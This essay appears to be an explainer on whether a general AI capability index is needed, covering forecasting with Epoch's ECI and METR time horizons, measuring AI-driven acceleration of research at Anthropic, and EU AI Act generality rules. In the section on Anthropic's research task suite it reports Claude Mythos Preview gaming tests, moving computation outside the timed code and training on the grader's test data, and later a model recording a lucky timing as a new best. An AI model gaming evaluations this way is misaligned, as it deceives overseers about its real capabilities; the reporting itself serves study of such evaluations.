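The assumption most likely to fail is that the prediction is right on average for this domain. If benchmarks overstate performance by 10 points relative to the firm's own contracts, the combined estimate will be about 5 points too high, and its standard error will not reflect this bias. The firm can at least check whether its two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Here the gap is 0.15 and its standard error is 0.14, so they are compatible. If the general number had predicted 0.95, the gap would have been 2.5 standard errors, and the firm would do better to rely on its own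 contracts and find out what the benchmarks failed to measure.

The 0.10 also has to match the typical error of such predictions in practice. Epoch's published intervals cover only uncertainty about the ECI itself, not about how a given ECI translates into contract reviews. The firm could estimate the error from models it has already tested, by fitting a line to their success rates against their ECIs and measuring how far the points fall from it. Those distances would include the noise in the firm's own tests. If it had tested each earlier model on 25 contracts, the typical distance would be about 0.14 even if the true prediction error were 0.10. If the true error were 0.20, the general number would be only as informative as testing the new model on about six contracts.

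The combined estimate is still below the firm's break-even rate of 0.70, so the decision not to use the model stands. From the local test alone, the firm would expect to lose $10 per contract by using the model, with roughly a 15% chance that the true rate is above break-even. With the combined estimate, the expected loss is about $3 and the chance is 35%. The combined estimate is more precise than the local test, but it leaves the firm less sure what to do because it is closer to 0.70. Marking another batch of contracts looked hardly worthwhile after the first 25, but it could now be worth the cost.

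## Forecasting without a general number

Unlike the law firm, which can always mark another batch of contracts, forecasters ask about models that nobody has built yet, so their only evidence is how earlier models scored. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes the ECI as a single scale for comparing models over time. Forecasters use it to continue a trend after individual benchmarks saturate, look for changes in the pace of progress, and estimate how models will do in domains that have no test. Claim (c), that a general number adds nothing once evaluators have measured each domain, therefore requires bounded measures to do all three.

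### When a test runs out

A benchmark's trend ends when the benchmark saturates, and it is hard to connect that trend to the next benchmark's. Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam was released, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. The exam is harder than MMLU, an older test that also covers many subjects, but it is hard to say by how much, so the two sets of scores don't form one trend. By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so Humanity's Last Exam may soon need a successor too.

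METR tried to avoid this problem by putting tasks of very different lengths into one suite. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which describes even the expanded suite of January 2026 as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

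Extending a task suite takes a lot of work. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 but re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. Some old models were no longer available, and others needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. Only models tested on both versions can connect the old trend to the new one, so each extension can lose some of the historical data.

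None of this requires a measure of general capability. An evaluator can keep a trend going within one domain by writing harder tests and running some of the same models on both. But the ECI can help while a domain is waiting for its next test. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and when Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 169 in early November, which implies a horizon of about

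2.3 × 2^((169 − 150)/5) = 32 hours.

On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated measurements, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. So the estimate from the ECI was close, though it could easily have been further off. The same calculation would give about 60 hours if a doubling took 4 points, and about 20 hours if it took 6.

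### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated within a single domain. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

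By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate itself was weak evidence. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

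The forecast's error was mostly in the growth rate. Opus 4.5 came out about 13 months before the end of 2026, so if horizons double every d months, the record at the end of the year should be about 4.9 × 2^(13/d) hours. A doubling time of seven months gives 18 hours, four months gives 47, and 3.6 months, which Faisal reports as the current pace, gives 60. Cotra was forecasting one measure in one domain about a year ahead, and the plausible answers still differed threefold.

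It isn't clear that a general number would have prevented this mistake. METR's data already showed signs of a faster recent trend, and Cotra had to decide how far to trust a few recent points over six years of history. Someone extrapolating the ECI has to make the same choice.

The trend within METR's domain is otherwise fairly robust. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes people as exact, although the estimate often rests on only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so a forecast of when models will reach 100 hours could be about four months early or late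 even if the trend is right. The doubling time might also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the analysis could not test.

Hours may also stop being a meaningful unit for very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but they can share a month-long project, and many long projects may be collections of shorter tasks. If so, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length, and measuring a horizon in hours would no longer be useful. Cotra expects that this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Still, extending METR's curve to a year of work assumes that a year-long task differs from a one-hour task only in length.

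### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and two that Epoch built for the purpose. Epoch based one of these on several mathematics benchmarks and the other on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch tested eight curves on each metric, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, measured how well the curve predicted later results, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off. This method resembles real forecasting, and it penalises flexible curves that fit the past well but predict badly.

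A single straight line fit the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index poorly. The best fit overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models got a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves, including a hyperbola, fit individual metrics nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate of growth. The choice of curve matters for long forecasts, because the acceleration has already happened if the two lines are right but has barely begun if the hyperbola is.

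WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any change of pace harder to detect.

Epoch warns that the three accelerating metrics mostly concern programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

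These results are fairly good news for people who want only bounded measures. The software and mathematics results alone would have revealed the break, while a forecaster looking only at the ECI would have missed WeirdML's steady pace, even though the ECI includes WeirdML. A general trend can hide uneven progress, which Epoch found only by looking at separate domains.

Combining many tests makes it easier to spot a change early, because any one test is noisy and has few record-setting models, but early detection is still difficult. If progress on the ECI doubled tomorrow, from the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for reasoning models to 28, the record would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. That gap is not much larger than the 3-point difference between Epoch's two published scores for GPT-6 Astra, which were 166 in one comparison and 169 in another. After six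 months the gap would be 7 points, which would be harder to dismiss.

Fable 5.2 illustrates the difficulty. In November, about two months after Astra's release, it beat Astra's ECI of 169 with a score of 174. At the usual rate, a 5-point gain takes roughly four months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note that the score is above the pre-Astra trend but is only one data point.

A larger claim about pace has already changed some forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had roughly doubled. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

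Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their argument depends heavily on how much AI itself contributed to the speed-up, which is a separate question from whether progress sped up at all. Lewis's doubts about whether ECI points are equal steps also apply to any claim that the pace has doubled.

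### The cyber jump of April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. With a useful forecast, network defenders would have expected this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the ECI's method. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

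Epoch published the cyber index in June, too late to warn of Mythos Preview. Having it earlier would probably not have helped much, because a forecaster who extended its trend line in March would have expected a model that strong in about November. Comparing a model with the trend can reveal a jump afterwards, but extending the trend assumes that there won't be one.

The available tests were also poor at detecting the jump. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, so the two models looked similar. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The difference became clear with harder new benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. An index limited to one domain depends on someone having recently written a hard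 enough test for that domain.

The general index was not much more useful. Epoch's analysis does not compare Mythos Preview's positions on the general ECI and the cyber index, so it doesn't show whether the model was just as far ahead in other fields. METR's time horizon for an early version of the model fell in the range where its task suite had become unreliable. Even an accurate general number could not have shown defenders that the largest gains would be in cybersecurity. Early signs in training led Anthropic to hold an internal review. Those signs were useful to people who could immediately test the model for specific dangers, but outsiders didn't have them.

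We should expect some sudden jumps on single benchmarks even when general progress is steady. At 14 ECI points a year, a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI goes from 20% to 80% in about 11 months, while one as shallow as WeirdML takes two and a half years. Researchers dispute how often AI's abilities surge like this. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, then presents research that challenges that view. Steepness doesn't fully explain Mythos Preview's results, though, because the model was still ahead of trend after Epoch's method adjusted for each benchmark's slope.

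Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, as opposed to exploiting known ones, so it looked at real discoveries. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so some of the rise probably came from more searching. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

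Someone using only bounded measures would therefore have had a good estimate of how well the model exploits flaws, but very little information about how well it finds them. The general factor is a reason to expect a model that is better at exploiting flaws to be better at finding them too, but the curl result is a reason not to rely on that expectation for any particular program.

### Domains that nobody can test yet

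METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the trends are similar, a forecaster can apply software's rate of progress even to a domain whose level is unknown. A domain with horizons 100 times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind, and at 3.6 months per doubling it would reach today's software level in about two years. Bounded measures alone can't support such a forecast for a domain with no history of its own.

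But software's rate may not carry over to work that requires judgement. METR's November update included some work of this kind, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. (The bar is presumably lower than producing something METR would use.)

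A forecaster can see that models improved over the year, but can't extrapolate from two verbal grades because the distance between them hasn't been measured. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A general number doesn't solve this problem, because most of the tests behind it have easily checked answers.

Some forecasters have used the ECI to estimate how well AI does research in practice, with poor results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. One extrapolation gave the best model on 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, implying an estimate of about 12 minutes. Even when Naam compared estimates for the same model,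 the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of this gap may come from the measurements. Naam's list of objections includes impossible tasks, and a few of these can shorten an 80% horizon a lot. Suppose that 15% of a company's tasks are impossible for any model, perhaps because they depend on a system it can't access. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed on 94% of the others. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula then gives a horizon about five times shorter. That is much less than a factor of 33, so a large gap would remain.

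Training may explain part of the rest. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's trend is unlikely to generalise because the suite measures what the leading developers are working on, chiefly cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning. It adds that only 14 tasks fell in the most important range of lengths at the time, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The ECI depends less on any single suite, but if developers train for most of its benchmarks, it will still overstate progress on work they don't train for.

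### Forecasts of named tasks

A strength of Cotra's January forecast is that it gave percentiles for a stated measure on a stated date, so readers could see by March that it was going wrong. If Astra's horizon is now about a working week, it has reached Cotra's 80th percentile more than a month early. The March guess of over 100 hours is still open. At the current doubling time, a 40-hour horizon in September would become about 80 hours by the end of December.

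People can also score forecasts of a general number, but the correct answer may change later. A bet that Astra's ECI would be at least 168 would have lost at one of Epoch's published values and won at the other. A question such as whether any AI agent will pass half the projects on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027 has a more stable answer, as long as the projects and the grading stay the same.

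Named tasks are also closer to the effects most people want to forecast. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, although executives have changed their companies' strategies because of it. Such effects depend on bottlenecks that no capability number measures. The law firm won't save more hours with a stronger model if its partners already spend all their spare time checking drafts. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview is useful in practice for finding security flaws largely because it raises fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check them. A forecast of how many companies attackers will breach would also need to account for how quickly companies install updates.

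| Forecasting question | Are bounded measures enough? |
|---|---|
| When will a model be able to do a particular task? | Yes, if the test stays usable until then |
| Has progress in one domain sped up? | Yes, though a change may take longer to detect |
| Has AI progress as a whole sped up? | Only after someone combines the domains |
| How good will the next model be at something nobody tests? | No |
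| How will AI affect jobs or security? | No, and a general number isn't enough either |

A forecaster who answers the question about AI as a whole by counting the domains where progress sped up is still choosing weights, even without a general number. Progress sped up on three of Epoch's four metrics, but counting each metric equally gives mathematics double weight because it has two indices, and gives WeirdML as much weight as all of METR's software tasks. The forecaster has not defended these weights, and critics made the same complaint about general scores.

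When a domain has no test, a general number is better than nothing and is sometimes the only guide available. The evidence suggests using it with a wide margin for work with checkable answers, where trends in different domains look alike. It is a much weaker guide to work that depends on judgement. In either case, a few dozen real tasks from the domain would soon be more useful than the general number, which added almost nothing for the law firm once the firm had 400 marked contracts.

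## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

AI research is an occupation, so a few dozen real tasks ought to show how well a model does it. Developers have a special reason to find out, because if AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, progress could become very fast and every hazard on the developers' lists would arrive sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic's safety policy had a capability threshold for this. A model would cross it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, for reasons related to the automation of research.

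A bounded measure suits the first condition, because someone could list and sample the work of Anthropic's researchers. The second condition is that progress in AI as a whole has doubled its pace. Checking that requires a general measure of AI capability on which each point represents an equal amount of progress. This is the hardest case for the claim that nobody needs a general number, because a named company has to make a decision that depends on something no list of tasks covers.

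Dropping the second condition, as someone who wants only bounded measures might propose, could make the threshold trigger too late. Anthropic wants it to trigger early in a feedback loop, and a company might double its pace long before it could do without its senior researchers. METR (2026) raised this problem in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

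### A task suite that no longer rules anything out

To rule out a research speed-up, Anthropic used to give each model a set of bounded research tasks and compare the results with what an expert could do in a given number of hours. In one task the model makes a piece of code run faster, and a 300-fold speed-up counts as 40 hours of expert work. Failing these tasks was good evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to accelerate research. Claude Mythos Preview reached a 399-fold speed-up on that task, and passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that have one. Passing doesn't show that a model can accelerate research, because all the tasks are well defined and easy to check, so the suite now provides little evidence either way.

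The scores were also unstable. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic hadn't seen before on these tests. On one task it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed, and on another it trained a forecasting model on the grader's own test data. Anthropic excluded those runs.

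### The slope ratio

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a general measure to look for acceleration, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic calculates it with the ECI's formula but mostly its own data. The data cover about 300 models, most from Epoch AI's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

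Anthropic takes its own models' best scores and drops any model that did not set a new company record. It plots the rest against time, picks one model as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to each side. The measure is

slope ratio = (points per year after the break) / (points per year before it).

A ratio of 1 means no change of pace, and 2 means a doubling. With Mythos Preview as the latest model, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across three breakpoints. The lowest figure came from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. The highest came from a break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview.

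Such a short period makes the ratio very sensitive to release dates. Suppose a company's record has been rising 14 points a year and its next model scores 8 points higher. If that model comes out after two months, the new pace is 48 points a year and the ratio is 3.4. If the company releases the same model a month later, the ratio is 2.3.

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and separately removed whole families of them. The ratio stayed relatively stable, although the error bars on Mythos Preview's score were large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a strong model. But these checks can't show how the ratio would change if benchmarks missing from the list were added, which is the same problem the law firm had with its register.

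Anthropic defends the measure mainly as a way to rule out acceleration by AI. If overall progress has not sped up, AI has probably not accelerated it, though something else, such as slower growth in computing power, could hide the effect. In April the measure could not rule out acceleration, so Anthropic had to explain the bend some other way.

### Four reasons for discounting the bend

Anthropic's most direct reason was that people had made the advances behind the gains. It interviewed the researchers involved, who said they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that this evidence is the hardest to support publicly, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers some additional detail.

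The measure also has a timing problem. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave, while Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in the models built with it. This is a fair reason not to attribute the slope to Mythos Preview, but it is also a serious weakness in the measure, because a developer that waits for the slope to change will learn how a model affected the pace of research only after its successors exist. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the slope ratio.

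The third reason concerned productivity. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this gain less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold.

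The card doesn't give the formula, but a common simple form is

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^e,

where e measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. For a 40-fold gain to double progress, e has to be about 0.19, and a fourfold gain then multiplies progress by only 1.3. If e were 0.4, a fourfold gain would multiply progress by 1.7, and a gain of less than sixfold would be enough to double it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a number that is difficult to measure and that readers of the card cannot check.

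Finally, Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than people first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims biases the follow-up.

None of the four reasons uses the AECI, and the final judgement rested mostly on talking to staff and watching their work. From this, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In one published example, the model reran identical code in many of about 160 experiments and recorded a lucky timing as a new best. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50%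 chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software.

That is evidence about the first condition. Anthropic extended it to the second by arguing that a model could hardly double the pace of progress unless it could replace many senior researchers or had extreme specialised skills, which staff would notice. The argument is plausible, but it makes the general condition depend on a bounded one, and METR had objected to something similar in its review of the February report.

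### How Anthropic used the measure later

Claude Opus 4.7 came out days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 put it about 1 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 set no record, so it did not affect the slope ratio. Later cards gave lower estimates than April's highest. Mowshowitz reports a figure of about 1.7 from a card for a Haiku model and a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the September card for Opus 5.5.

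Anthropic's August risk report contains the best evidence that a general capability score can miss progress in this domain. It describes an internal model that, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Yet the model scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for internal use and did not give it many general skills.

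In its published August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called more than a doubling plausible. It put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

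### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Part of a researcher's job is deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model does this with eight private tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes an experiment but never writes the code for it. A fixed second agent carries out the experiment on one chip, and the loop repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time.

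Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, using the same second agent but no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task set the standard. The score is

compute multiplier = (chip hours the expert needed to reach a score) / (chip hours the model needed).

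Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning its choice of experiments was worth about as much as giving the expert a chip 2.3 times as fast. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

This is strong evidence that the best models choose experiments at least as efficiently as good researchers when a task has a clear score and quick feedback, but weaker evidence about research that lacks them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models on four tasks, the multipliers roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions for ideas with no precedent in the literature and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose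 which problem to work on.

Even in a bounded test, a claim of acceleration can depend heavily on the choice of scale. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace.

The difference could arise because returns diminish over a run. Suppose an expert reaches 80% of their final score after 10 hours, 95% after 20 and 100% after 40. A model that reaches 80% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. One that reaches 95% has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that reaches 100% has a multiplier of 1. The first doubling took 15 percentage points and the second only 5, so steady gains in score would look like acceleration in chip hours. Chip hours are probably the better unit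 for this decision, since computing power limits many experiments, but choosing the unit is still a judgment.

A compute multiplier also does not directly measure the pace of AI progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the ECI to connect the two. They find that the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2, and substitute this into an existing forecasting model that had assumed about 8. With this change, the model's probability that improvements in research judgement alone could repeatedly accelerate progress rises from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the same relationship holds in real laboratories. The bounded test could inform the threshold's second condition only in combination with the ECI, a general measure.

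### Counting code and timing developers

Another approach is to measure research output without testing models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

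Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that researchers' total output had more than doubled, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a simple formula, the answer is sensitive to code's share of the inputs to research. If that share is a third and the other inputs stay the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or 2, times the research. If the share is a fifth, it gives 1.5 times. Either result would then have to be converted from research output to the pace of progress, as Anthropic did with its survey.

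Controlled experiments should give better evidence than code counts, but they have become hard to run. METR had been giving software developers tasks to do with and without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought developers had probably become faster since early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

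### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, combined all these kinds of evidence. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, worked from records, and did not try the unreleased models themselves.

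In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis had argued in principle that the data can't determine the spacing of the scale, and this range shows how much the choice of spacing affects the estimate.

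*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR's access to unreleased models did improve the evidence. Mowshowitz explains that the data from public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible. It also shortens the delay that weakened the April measure, because METR could date those models by when most of Anthropic's employees got access.

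General scores cannot show why the pace changed, and for this METR relied on the company's records and staff. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Staff polled on Slack said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. (With the exponent of 0.19 implied by Anthropic's April reasoning, a 12-fold gain would multiply progress by about 1.6.)

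Readers can check little of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose where Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz says the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute, but outside researchers could at least have debated it.

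### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold depends partly on how the company words it. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimate into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. This follows if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The April wording required AI itself to be responsible for something like a doubling, so Anthropic would still be somewhat short of it.

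The version of the policy in force since July sets a different test, which Cotra (2026) quotes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, reads its findings as showing that Anthropic has already met this test. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

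The July wording calls for both kinds of measure. Judging whether the pace has doubled takes a general number, but estimates of the AECI slope ratio range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The evidence on whether AI is a plausible cause is bounded and stronger, and includes computing records, staff interviews and tests like TasteVal, although the public can see only part of it. Because the wording requires only a plausible cause and counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, the company can act before its slope ratio is precise.

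## Regulation without a general measure

Anthropic wrote its own threshold and has already reworded it once. A government has to write one rule for every developer, and breaking that rule can lead to fines or prison. Several existing and proposed rules depend on how capable a model is in general. If nobody can measure that, legislators need to base those rules on something else.

### Generality in the EU AI Act

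The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires regulators to judge general ability in two decisions. The first is whether a model is "general-purpose", which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The second is whether a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A model is classified this way if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its developer must then identify, assess and reduce the risks, which can involve expensive testing.

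The Act gives a rough proxy for each judgement. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law, treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, such as predicting missing words. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

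Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes training operations as only one approximation of a model's capability. It calls for regulators to adjust the threshold for training operations over time and supplement it with benchmarks that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Critics think nobody can build such a general measure.

The answer now has financial consequences. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had asked outside experts how to make both judgements, and published their proposals in 2025.

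### Generality from four abilities

John Burden argued in 2024 that a general system's tasks are unlimited. He then led the proposal for deciding which models are general-purpose, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). It measures, in five steps, a few abilities that many tasks require, rather than trying to list the tasks.

1. Decide exactly what is under test, including any tools such as web search, and exclude models that cannot take instructions for new tasks.
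2. Choose the abilities. Burden and colleagues start from a list of 14, which draws on theories of human intelligence, and keep four: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.
3. Rate each test question for how much of each ability it demands. A language model does this with written rubrics, using the ADeLe method, whose collection has more than 16,000 rated questions.
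4. For each ability, find the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Evaluators ignore questions that demand more of some other ability, so a failure at arithmetic doesn't count against a model's reading.
5. Combine the four results, either by averaging them and comparing the average with a threshold, or by counting how many abilities pass.

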